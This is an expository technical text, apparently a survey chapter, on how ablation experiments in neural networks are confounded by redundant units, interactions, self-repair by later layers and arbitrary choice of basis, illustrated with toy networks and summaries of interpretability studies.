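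They measure accuracy, which can also produce a positive interaction when no units are duplicated. Suppose the right digit's logit leads by 3, and two units each contribute 2 to that lead. Removing either unit leaves a lead of 1, so the answer is still right, but removing both makes the lead −1, so the answer is wrong. The interaction is +1 in accuracy but 0 in the logit difference.

Even with logits, a positive interaction can come from units that oppose each other. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) measured groups of attention heads on a task that requires choosing the right name from two. Some heads promote the right name and others suppress it. Removing the suppressing heads raised the right name's lead, but by much less once the promoting heads were gone, because there was less left to suppress. The joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by 1.83 logits.

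A negative interaction is ambiguous too. In the hiker network, removing a has no effect, removing b has an effect of 1, and removing both has no effect, so the interaction is −1. The interaction is also −1 in BOTH, where both units are necessary.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that one signed number per pair can't keep different kinds of cooperation apart. They instead measure how much a unit contributes in every possible state of the other units. Its unique part is its smallest contribution. Its redundant part is its contribution when all the others are off, minus the unique part. Its synergistic part is its largest contribution minus its contribution when all the others are off. They define these by reductions in loss, but the same calculation works on the toy networks' outputs:

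| Network | Contribution with the other unit off | Contribution with the other unit on | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVERAGE | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| EITHER | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| BOTH | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The number of states doubles with each additional unit. Aghilar and colleagues could test all 1,024 states of ten heads in GPT-2, but for larger sets they have to sample states and may miss the one in which a unit contributes least.

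### Copies that dropout encourages

Training with dropout favours networks that duplicate information across units. Morcos and colleagues repeated their comparison of true and shuffled labels on networks trained to read handwritten digits with 10%, 20% or 30% of the units dropped. All the networks kept almost all of their accuracy on the training images until the share of units removed reached the share dropped in training. Beyond that point, the networks that had memorised shuffled labels soon lost their accuracy, while those trained on true labels kept much more of it, with similar results at all three dropout rates.

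Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorising network can become robust to dropout by copying what one unit stores into several others. Training rewards only enough copies to withstand the dropout rate it uses. If a piece of information has c copies, removing a random share p of the units eliminates all of them with probability of about p^c. With 10% dropout, two copies reduce this risk to 1%. If a researcher later removes half of the units, the risk rises to 25%.

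The removal curves fit this account but don't locate any copies. A network could instead spread each memorised label over many units whose small contributions add up, as AVERAGE does, with just enough margin to survive dropout in training. That network would also fail soon after the fraction of units removed passed the dropout rate used in training. Removing small groups of units and recording the logits could distinguish the two, because only copies would have a positive interaction.

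### Removing groups

Even the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so researchers usually need a reason to suspect that particular units belong together. Meyes and colleagues, for example, grouped filters in VGG-19 by the similarity of their weights.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, groups attention heads by how strongly each head's weights let it read what another writes. One group in GPT-2 small contained 30 heads, including all five that earlier methods had identified as induction heads. Induction heads copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. To measure copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and recorded how much lower the loss was on the repeat. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with their means eliminated 94.7% of this gain. Replacing only those of the five induction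 heads eliminated 60.8%, and replacing those of random sets of 30 heads, with the same number in each layer as the group, eliminated a median of 1.9%.

Wang concludes that the other 25 heads, which do almost nothing individually, provide redundant machinery for copying. The result shows that the five known heads are not the whole mechanism, but 25 separate small contributions, added together, could also account for the remaining 34 points. Calculating the interaction would require knowing the effect of removing the 25 heads while leaving the five on.

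The replacement value affects interactions as well as single effects. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, the effects of single groups and pairs left 0.319 logits of the joint effect of three groups unexplained with mean ablation, and 0.601 logits with zero ablation.

### Removing a unit when others are already off

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that measurements of single units in an intact network can fail to distinguish a perfect backup from an irrelevant unit. We can see why by adding to EITHER a third unit, h3, that is on but connected to nothing. In the intact network, h2 and h3 have the same activation, and both have a gradient and an ablation effect of zero. Once h1 is off, removing h2 lowers the output by 1, while removing h3 still has no effect.

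Their method starts from a set of units S that the researcher supplies. It measures the size of every other unit's ablation effect with S on and with S off, then ranks those units by how much the effect grows when S is off. This takes two runs per candidate plus two baseline runs, or 284 in all for the 141 candidate heads they tested. The number of runs doesn't depend on how many interactions link each candidate to S.

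The method was tested on the name task in GPT-2 small. Removing the three main heads that copy the right name changed that name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The method ranked a random backup head above a random other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score from the intact model. Replacing the three main heads with other sets of three that did similar damage at similar depths lowered the method's figure to about 40%, so general disruption doesn't explain the result.

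The main limitation is that the researcher must supply S. In the name task, S came from earlier work that had traced the mechanism by hand. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, instead build the set automatically with a greedy search. They tested five language models on copying a website's domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. At each step, with the heads already chosen switched off, the search adds the head whose removal does the most further damage. It stops after ten heads, or sooner if the next head adds less than 5% of the first head's effect. Choosing ten heads from 30 candidates this way takes at most 255 evaluations, while testing every set of ten would take about 30 million.

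The search found only three to five of the 20 heads that they had chosen by scoring heads separately, yet they report that removing either set did equal damage. This doesn't show that the sets duplicate each other. If removing either set is enough to stop the model copying the address, the model needs both, as in BOTH. The sets may also differ because the separate scores came from activation patching as well as ablation.

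Kadir and colleagues say that their search can credit redundant heads that would be missed by screening each head separately. But the 30 candidates are the heads with the largest individual effects, so a perfectly duplicated head would never enter the search. Adding some low-scoring heads to the candidates would reduce this problem but require more runs.

### Keeping only a chosen set

Another approach is to switch off everything except a chosen set and see whether the output survives. Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *SUNY*, score sets of filters in image classifiers both ways. If p is the original probability of the class, the two scores are

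necessity = (p − probability without the set) / p,

sufficiency = (probability with only the set) / p.

In the toy networks, one unit in EITHER has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1 for the output. A unit in BOTH has the reverse scores, and a unit in AVERAGE has 0.5 for each. Keeping a unit therefore reveals duplicates that removing it would miss. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes OR, AND and ADDER gates, and finds that existing search methods fail to isolate the OR gates.

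More than one set of units can be sufficient. Keeping only h1 reproduces the output of EITHER perfectly, and so does keeping only h2. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) discusses evidence that several sets of components can each reproduce a model's behaviour exactly. Sufficiency tests are also especially sensitive to the replacement value, as Oskin's experiments showed, because they turn off nearly the whole network.

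One way to check for a duplicate is to remove the set and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this after finding sets of connections that four models use to represent whether something is alive. The second search found almost nothing that could restore the behaviour. This is evidence against a compact duplicate, although, according to the study, a backup could be spread over many more connections or appear only on other data.

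### Responsibility

Responsibility gives a unit partial credit if it becomes decisive only after other changes. It is defined as

responsibility = 1/(1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that make the unit decisive. A unit in BOTH is decisive already, so k is 0 and its responsibility is 1. In EITHER, one must first switch off the other unit, so k is 1 and the responsibility is ½. If six units each suffice, each has a responsibility of 1/6.

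Debbi (2021), in *Causal Explanation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, weights filters by their responsibility in a method called CexCNN. The weights help locate the parts of an image that led to the network's decision and choose which filters to prune. Ablating a filter alone may have no effect if it has a duplicate, but having a duplicate does not reduce the filter's responsibility to zero.

Xuan and colleagues object that responsibility measures the number of causes but not the size of their effects. Suppose a class wins if its probability is above 0.5. On one image, removing a filter lowers the probability from 0.51 to 0.49, so its responsibility is 1. On another image, removing a filter lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.55. This filter's effect is 22 times as large, but removing it alone doesn't make the class lose, so its responsibility is at most ½. Responsibility also depends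 on the threshold that defines the outcome. A unit in AVERAGE has a responsibility of 1 if the outcome is "output above 0.75", and ½ if it is "output above 0.25".

Finding k can require a long search. In a layer with 512 filters, ruling out k = 2 for one filter means testing it with each of the 130,305 pairs of other filters.

Xuan and colleagues account for effect size by removing many groups of filters, dividing each group's effect equally among its members, and adding up each filter's shares. Equal division gives a useless filter as much credit as an important one in the same group. Their necessity score also considers only filters that have relatively large effects when removed alone, so it can miss exact duplicates. The sufficiency score is more likely to find them, because each duplicate works without the other.

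### Overlapping damage in recent studies

Many papers use "redundancy" for a joint effect smaller than the sum, whereas in EITHER the joint effect is larger than the sum. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), for example, calls the joint effect minus the sum "synergy" and interprets negative values as redundancy. A negative value does mean that the damage from the two removals overlaps, but the damage also overlaps in BOTH, where neither unit can replace the other.

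This can lead to the wrong conclusion about a model. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. Removing two features linked to the same biological pathway had 0.74 times the summed effect of removing each alone. For three features, the ratio was 0.59. The paper concludes that the features carry redundant information, and that the model probably doesn't combine them in logical operations that require several signals at once. But BOTH is such an operation and has a ratio of 0.5, so ratios below 1 can't rule it out.

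Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, examined heads involved in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, in the language model Gemma-2-9B. They measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after removal:

| Heads removed | Joint effect | Sum of single effects | Their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, heads 9 and 3 | 0.032 | 0.018 | Synergistic |
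| Layer 22, heads 10 and 11 | 0.004 | 0.019 | Strongly redundant |
| Six highest-priority heads | 0.006 | 0.032 | Heads compensate for each other |

They describe heads 10 and 11, along with one from layer 18, as backups that can substitute for one another. Removing substitutes should do little damage one at a time and much more together, but the reverse happens with these heads. The single effects of heads 10 and 11 add up to 0.019, so at least one of them must be 0.0095 or more, over twice the joint effect. Removing the second head must therefore undo part of the change from removing the first. This would happen if the two heads push the model's predictions in opposite directions. Also, six heads cannot compensate for each other when all six are off.

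KL divergence makes these ratios harder to interpret because, for small changes, it grows with the square of the shift in the logits. If two heads shift the logits equally and in the same direction, removing both doubles the shift and quadruples the divergence. The joint effect is then twice the sum of the separate effects, even though the heads don't interact. The "synergistic" pair, with a ratio of about 1.7, could therefore be two heads whose logit shifts simply add.

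Finding no effect when units are removed is also weak evidence of redundancy. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention patterns matched known gene regulation, then removed up to 50 of the highest-ranked. The model's score for predicting which genes respond when an experimenter suppresses another gene barely changed, from 0.704 to 0.701, while removing 20 random heads lowered it slightly but significantly, to 0.697. Kendiukhov interprets this as evidence that the function is distributed redundantly, but the highest-ranked heads may instead be irrelevant to the prediction.

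The score may also have been measured too early in the network for the removals to affect it. In an earlier test in the same paper, the attention patterns of layer 13 scored 0.704. If the ablation experiments used those patterns too, removing anything after them couldn't change the result. This would explain why the score stayed at exactly 0.704 when Kendiukhov removed every head in layer 14, or the two-layer blocks within layers 13 to 15. To show redundancy, an experiment would have to remove larger groups before the point of measurement and find that this does much more damage than removing their members separately.

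## When later units offset the removal

When two units duplicate each other, removing one does not change what the other does. Units can also work in sequence, so that a later unit takes an earlier one's output as input. Removing the earlier unit then changes what the later one does, and the change can hide part of the damage.

Suppose a unit adds 1.0 to the output, and a later unit reads this signal and adds −0.4 times its value. The output is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. Removing the first unit eliminates both its 1.0 and the later unit's −0.4, because the later unit no longer has a signal to read. The output therefore falls by 0.6, to 0.

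The first unit contributes 1.0 directly to the output, which is its direct effect. Ablation measures its total effect, which is 0.6. This is the change in the output when a researcher removes the unit and everything after it responds.

In a transformer, researchers can calculate direct effects without removing any units. Just before the last matrix turns the residual stream into logits, the model divides the stream by a measure of its size. If researchers hold this divisor fixed, each unit's output adds a separate amount to each logit, and that amount is the unit's direct effect. Only units at the final token position have a direct effect on the prediction, because units at earlier positions can affect it only through later attention heads.

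### Two ways to lose only 0.6

Self-repair means that the output falls by less than the removed unit's direct effect. In the example, the self-repair is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. McGrath and colleagues describe two simple arrangements that produce it. In one, a later unit always cancels part of the first unit's signal. In the other, a later unit does nothing until the first unit goes missing. Two more toy networks show the difference, with a as the first unit's activation, normally 1:

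- OPPOSE: a − 0.4a
- BACKUP: a + 0.4(1 − a)

| Network | Intact output | Output without the first unit | Direct effect | Total effect | Later unit's contribution, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPPOSE | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4, then 0 |
| BACKUP | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0, then 0.4 |

The direct effect, the total effect and the self-repair are the same in both networks. Holding the later unit at its usual activation doesn't distinguish them either, because removing the first unit then lowers the output by 1.0 in each. The networks differ in what the later unit does when nothing has been removed. Removing only the later unit raises the output of OPPOSE from 0.6 to 1.0 but leaves the output of BACKUP at 1.0.

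### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in a Chinchilla language model with 7 billion weights. They used 1,209 prompts that stop just before a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays, and recorded the logit of the model's top prediction. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with that layer's output on other prompts, using 15 different replacements.

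They expected total effects to be at least as large as direct effects, since removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that use its output. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. To find out why, they measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after each removal, and added up the changes:

compensation = sum over later layers of (direct effect after removal − direct effect before removal).

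In their examples, removing one attention layer made a later one contribute much more to the top prediction. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Many of the late two-layer blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top prediction, lowered it less after the removal.

An attention layer's direct effect best predicted compensation at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts. That figure measures how predictable the compensation is, not how large it is. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 1.0 would have a total effect of about 0.3.

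Attention layers provided much of the compensation for removals early in the network. By layer 23, almost all of it came from two-layer blocks that now opposed the top prediction less. The most predictable compensation therefore looks more like OPPOSE than BACKUP.

An earlier study of the name task in GPT-2 small suggested that training with dropout causes self-repair. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would make backups useful. Otherwise, a backup would seem to waste capacity, because the model never loses a layer in normal use. OPPOSE doesn't raise this puzzle, because the later unit could have another purpose, such as limiting the model's confidence, with repair as a side effect.

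### Single heads on ordinary text

A whole layer is a large thing to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads instead, and tested several families of models on ordinary text. They recorded the logit of the correct next token and defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

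If removing a head lowers its direct effect from 0.5 to 0 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

For each head, they averaged the self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, the logit rose after they removed a head that had been directly increasing it. For one head in Pythia-410M with large direct effects, they found no clear relationship between its direct effect on a token and the change in that token's logit. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism and follows no simple rule.

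Some of the repair came from the final normalisation step, which contains no units that could respond. Let S be its divisor in the intact model and S′ the divisor after the removal. If no later unit changes its output,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the residual stream enough to make S/S′ 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% growth in the other contributions alone makes it look as if more than half of the head's direct effect has been repaired.

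When the researchers replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M with its output on other text, the normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens. It shrank on 99% of them when they used the mean output instead, and on all of them when they used zero. They estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. They treat this figure as a rough guide because they had to limit each token's share to between 0% and 100% to get a usable average. Elsewhere the paper gives 30% as normalisation's share of the self-repair, which would usually be a smaller amount.

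Rushing and Nanda also found individual neurons that contribute to self-repair. Many of these neurons normally lower the correct token's logit, and lower it less after the head is removed, as the later unit does in OPPOSE. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each two-layer block, but in more than 40% of the cases tested, a single neuron in the last block made up for at least 10% of the removed head's direct effect.

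These neurons differed from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens. The researchers also estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last block change slightly after a removal, some helping the repair and some working against it, and that these changes largely cancel. Choosing the neurons with the largest helpful changes on each token therefore makes the repair look more concentrated than it is.

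### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair does follow a simple rule. Earlier studies compared an intact model with one missing a component, but researchers can't tell from two points whether a later unit switches on suddenly or changes in proportion to the damage. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the size of the disturbance.

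They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact. The readout was the margin, the average logit of the correct answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's tokens. They then looked for the neurons that carried the verdict, which they call the core, and gave each core neuron the activation it had on the partner statement:

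| Model | Core neurons | Verdict, intact | Verdict, core swapped | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

The verdict is the margin on a true statement plus the margin on its false partner. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the core carries more than half of it. However, the swap both removes the core's signal and adds the opposite signal, so if the core carried the entire verdict, the swap would reverse it, a fall of 200%. The measured fall should therefore be halved, which puts the core's share at about 26% to 28% if effects roughly add up, still a remarkable share for one or two neurons out of hundreds of thousands.

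To vary the disturbance, they define a dose λ. Let m be the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two statements in a pair, and let d be its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement being tested. The activation at dose λ is

a(λ) = m − (λ/2) · d.

At a dose of 1 the neuron has its normal activation, and at −1 it has the partner's. At 0 its activation is halfway between the two and carries no information about which statement the model is reading.

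Any fixed replacement value v corresponds to a dose, λ = 2(m − v)/d. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner:

| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 (midpoint) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | 2 |

Zero ablation doesn't remove the signal here. On the true statement it pushes the neuron's activation well past its value for a false one, and on the false statement it doubles the usual signal. Mean ablation gives an average dose of 0 if the dataset contains equal numbers of true and false statements. But when a pair has similar activations, d is small and the dose can be large. Some doses reached 5.1. Replacing the activation with one from another statement of the same kind gives a dose of about 1, which changes almost nothing. Some of the noise in earlier studies may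 therefore come from researchers unknowingly giving each prompt a different dose.

### A constant plus a slope

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later units respond to each dose. Some of these units are single neurons, and others are directions inside a head or a two-layer block. With the core set to a chosen dose, they swapped a later unit's activation for its value on the partner statement, whose core had the mirror-image dose. The fall in the margin is the unit's contribution E. A positive contribution supports the correct verdict, and a negative one works against it. Their law is

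E(λ) = c + γλ,

where c is a constant and γ is a fixed slope. If γ is negative, the unit's contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and they call the unit a counterweight. If γ is positive, they call it a relay.

One neuron in Gemma, for example, promotes the word "wrong". Swapping the core changed its contribution from −1.42 to +0.47 on true statements and from −0.72 to +0.61 on false ones. The neuron normally works against the correct verdict, but supports it when the swapped core points to the incorrect one.

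They fitted the law at doses of 1, 0 and −1, using one slope per unit and separate constants for true and false statements. Of the 81 units that come after the core, 52 counterweights and 16 relays had slopes reliably different from zero. Seven of the other 13 had slopes close to zero, and six narrowly missed the threshold. The threshold applied only to the slope, so being one of the 68 doesn't mean a unit passed a test for a straight-line response.

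After fixing the fits, they ran a better test of the line with doses of ½ and −½. The lines accounted for about 90% of the variation in Llama and Qwen, 80% in Gemma and 65% in Mistral. But joining the nearest measured points gave about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a curve through the three original points gave about a sixth. The true response therefore bends slightly, but allowing for the bend hardly changes the slopes, so the line is a good approximation.

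The test used the same statements as the fit, and both new doses lie between those used for the fit, so it doesn't show how well the law predicts responses to larger doses or new statements. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off, and only ten of the 68 units stay on their lines. The law therefore doesn't apply to the zero ablation in the example above, which has doses of −2 and 2.

Normalisation explains little of this response, accounting for at most 4.5% of the change in contribution for the three units they checked in detail. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's larger estimate, because swapping an activation doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting a head often does.

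### What the weights predict

A slope might reflect the experiment rather than the network, so Ahmad and colleagues checked whether the weights alone could predict it. They measured how closely the pattern the core writes to the residual stream matches each later unit's input weights, compared with 2,000 random units or weight rows from the same layer. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the slope was 0.56 in Llama, 0.73 in Mistral, and 0.82 in both Qwen and Gemma.

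The alignment shows which later units are likely to respond strongly to the core, but not whether they are counterweights or relays. It also correlated about as closely with the size of a unit's contribution in the intact model as with its slope. This is good evidence that the responses depend on connections that existed before the core was disturbed, but weaker evidence that the later units were already opposing the core, because the later unit in BACKUP also needs a connection to the first unit.

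The same units responded in versions of the four models not yet trained to follow instructions, so instruction training didn't create the effect.

### Recruited by damage, or always pushing back?

Ahmad and colleagues interpret self-repair as the release of opposition that was already present before ablation, with no unit taking on a new role. The other interpretation is that some units take over the removed unit's function.

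The slope doesn't distinguish between these readings. If λ is the first unit's activation, the later unit contributes −0.4λ in OPPOSE and 0.4 − 0.4λ in BACKUP. Both slopes are −0.4, so both later units count as counterweights, but only the one in OPPOSE counteracts the first unit in the intact network, where λ = 1. The contribution at that point, c + γ, separates the two cases because it is −0.4 in OPPOSE and 0 in BACKUP.

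Adding the published constants and slopes gives a negative contribution for about 40 of the 52 counterweights, so most of them do oppose the correct verdict, but several do not. One direction in Mistral, with a constant of 0.302 and a slope of −0.083, supports the correct verdict in the intact model and supports it more when the core is swapped. Its contributions, according to its fitted line, are about +0.22 and +0.39 respectively.

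The 52 counterweights are also a selected group, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The proportion that offset a removal may differ among other units. All the main results come from one task, in which the model answers with a single word.

To test the law elsewhere, they used the name task in GPT-2 small, treating two of the heads that copy the right name as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the known mechanism followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.886, belonged to a head that earlier research had found to suppress whatever word the model is about to predict. The next steepest, −0.127, belonged to one of the known backup heads. The result depends partly on including the undisturbed runs. Without them, two of the later heads no longer had a reliable slope, while a head that comes before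 the core, and so can't respond to it, appeared to have one.

Gong and colleagues studied the same task and describe the backup heads as recruited by damage. When they removed the three main heads, the combined direct effect of the eight known backup heads rose from +0.57 to +1.68. The backup heads were therefore already helping in the intact model, so "release of opposition" doesn't describe the increase. Their contribution grew gradually as more of the main heads were removed, which a negative slope describes well.

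They also held the backup heads at their usual outputs while the main heads were off, and the right name's lead fell by a further 0.57. This confirms that the change in the backup heads limits the drop in the lead. It doesn't show that turning off the main heads recruited them, since the same test gives the same result in OPPOSE and BACKUP.

Rushing and Nanda found other evidence that these heads can copy names themselves. The heads sometimes do so in ordinary text, and they did so on the name task when given the residual stream that the main heads normally read. One explanation is that each layer corrects whatever error remains in the model's current guess. A later head would then copy the name only if an earlier one had not already done so, and the model would not need a special mechanism for detecting damage. Rushing and Nanda regard this as speculative, and note that the model doesn't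 seem to compensate at all for the removal of some kinds of head.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both kinds of response in the same experiment. They removed ten heads that promote the right name in GPT-2 XL, and later changes restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the name but now suppressed it less, 0.51 from the net response of all other heads and two-layer blocks, and the remaining 0.14 or so from normalisation. The 0.51 could include reduced opposition from units they had not identified as suppressors. Reduced opposition therefore explains at least about a third of the repair, but there is no good reason to assume it explains all of it.

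The amount of repair also depends on the size of the model. Gupta and colleagues removed heads with a combined direct effect of 0.5 logits from each of two models, but the total effects were different. Pythia-410M more than made up for the loss, and the correct name's lead rose by about 0.05 logits. In Pythia-12B, the lead fell by about 0.38. The smaller model normally applied about 1.1 logits of suppression and the larger one only 0.2, so the smaller model had much more suppression to release.

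In another test, the larger model, Pythia-12B, still had backup heads that partly made up for the removal of others. Removing heads with a direct effect of about 0.85 logits lowered the lead by 0.58. When selected backup heads were held at their usual outputs, the same removal lowered it by 0.88.

Each reading is probably right about some units. The evidence for constant opposition is strongest for the late two-layer blocks in Chinchilla, the suppressing heads in the name task and most of the counterweights in the true/false task. The evidence for backups is strongest for heads that copy names. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out units that contribute almost nothing until an ablation activates them.

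### Which number to report

Under either reading, the total effect measures what would happen if someone removed the unit. The readings differ on whether it also measures how much the unit contributed to the original output.

In OPPOSE, the total effect of 0.6 is the right measure, because the intact output is 0.6 and all of it depends on the first unit. The direct effect of 1.0 ignores opposition that the network always applies to this signal. In BACKUP, the total effect of 0.6 is too low, because the first unit supplied the whole output of 1.0 and the later unit supplied nothing. It would be better to report the direct effect of 1.0, measured by removing the first unit while holding the later one at its usual activation.

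It therefore makes sense to report both the direct and the total effect of a unit in a real network. If they differ a lot, the next step is to find the later units whose contributions changed most and remove each one alone from the intact network. If removing a later unit raises the output, that unit was counteracting the first one, and if the output stays the same or falls, it is more like a backup. The part due to normalisation is best reported separately, which only requires repeating the calculation with the divisor fixed.

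If the response is roughly linear, reporting the dose also helps. A later unit with a slope of −0.4 contributes 0.4 more at a dose of 0 than in the intact network, and 0.8 more at a dose of −1. Two researchers who replace the same activation with different values could therefore report amounts of self-repair that differ by a factor of two, even with the same network and prompt.

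## When later layers read combinations of units

Backup units and opposing units complicate the effect of a removal, but a single unit can also be the wrong thing to remove. Each layer computes weighted sums of the activations below it, so the output may depend on a particular combination of activations, which researchers call a direction. Removing one unit can remove only part of that direction.

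### Two features in two units

Suppose a network has computed two features of its input, f1 and f2, and stores them in two units as

h1 = (f1 + f2)/√2, h2 = (f1 − f2)/√2.

The next layer then computes the output

(h1 + h2)/√2 = f1.

The output is always f1, whatever the value of f2. When f1 is 1, single-unit removal gives these results:

| f2 | h1 | h2 | Intact output | Output without h1 | Output without h2 | Effect of h1 | Effect of h2 |
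|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.83 | −1.41 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

Only h1 seems to matter when f2 is 1, and only h2 when f2 is −1. When f2 is 3, removing h1 changes the output from 1 to −1, so h1 seems to contribute twice the output and h2 seems to reduce the output.

Unit h1 adds (f1 + f2)/2 to the output, and unit h2 adds (f1 − f2)/2. In the intact network, the two f2 terms cancel. Removing h1 leaves −f2/2 uncancelled, so the output now depends on f2, a feature that normally doesn't affect it.

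More careful scoring doesn't help. This network is linear, so gradient times activation, random masks at any keep probability and Shapley values all give the same scores as removing one unit at a time, and the pair interaction is always 0. Mean replacement doesn't help either, because if f1 is always 1 and f2 averages 0, replacing h1 with its mean changes the output by f2/2, which doesn't depend on f1.

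Averaging over inputs helps a little. If f2 averages 0, each unit has an average effect of 0.5, as in AVERAGE. But the average absolute effect grows with the spread of f2. It is 0.5 when f2 is 1 or −1 equally often, and 1.5 when f2 is 3 or −3 equally often. Ranking units by average absolute effect could therefore put both units near the top of a layer because of a feature that does not affect the output.

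Each unit's score correctly predicts the effect of overwriting that unit. But ranking h1 and h2 cannot show that the output depends on f1, because the ranking does not include f1.

### How far rectifiers help

In a purely linear network, the choice of units is arbitrary. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives the standard argument. Multiply a layer's activations by a rotation matrix O, and let the next layer multiply by its inverse:

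W2 O⁻¹ O W1 x = W2 W1 x.

The network computes the same function as before, but its units now have different activations. Any unit could therefore represent any feature.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives the transformer's residual stream as an example of a representation with no privileged basis, meaning that the architecture does not single out any set of coordinates. Zeroing a block of those coordinates, as in the misplaced cut that Huang found, therefore does not isolate any particular feature.

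A rectifier acts on each unit separately, so rotating the activations beforehand can now change the output. In the third row of the table, a rectifier would change h2 from −1.41 to 0, and the output would be 2 instead of 1. The next layer couldn't correct this, because many pairs of f1 and f2 would give the same two activations after the rectifier. If each feature had its own unit, the values 1 and 3 would pass through the rectifier unchanged.

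Rectifiers therefore encourage a network to align its features with its units, but don't force it to. The first two rows contain no negative activations, so a rectifier would leave them unchanged. It would also preserve the information in the third row if the network added a bias of 2 to h2 and the next layer compensated for it. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) accordingly treats the legitimacy of analysing a layer unit by unit as something to investigate.

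The evidence from trained networks is mixed. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases* rotated a layer at random and tested whether the later layers could learn to undo the rotation. It concluded that the basis matters, but a network doesn't need a unique basis to reach the same accuracy.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to describe activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Circuits made of neurons performed as well as circuits made of the same number of features. Neurons in the two-layer blocks can therefore be sensible units, at least on the tasks tested, even though coordinates of the residual stream are not.

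### Removing random directions from a classifier

If units were no more meaningful than other directions, removing a random direction should do the same kind of damage as removing a unit. Zhou and colleagues tested this on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and the last group of layers in ResNet18. They rotated the layer's activations at random, set one rotated coordinate to zero, and rotated back. The rotation gave as many new directions as there were units. Without the zeroing step, the two rotations cancel, so accuracy stays the same.

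Removing random directions did less damage than removing units, both to the worst-hit class and to overall accuracy. But the gap in overall accuracy was so small that Zhou and colleagues magnified the plot's scale a thousand times to show it. They conclude that not every removal would cause class-specific damage.

This is good evidence that units aren't arbitrary, but random directions are a weak baseline. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 feature maps. If only the bed unit were active, removing a random direction would lower its activation by 1/256 of its value on average. Removing a random direction would have almost as little effect on a meaningful combination of five units. The experiment therefore shows that units are better than typical directions, but they may be worse than the best ones.

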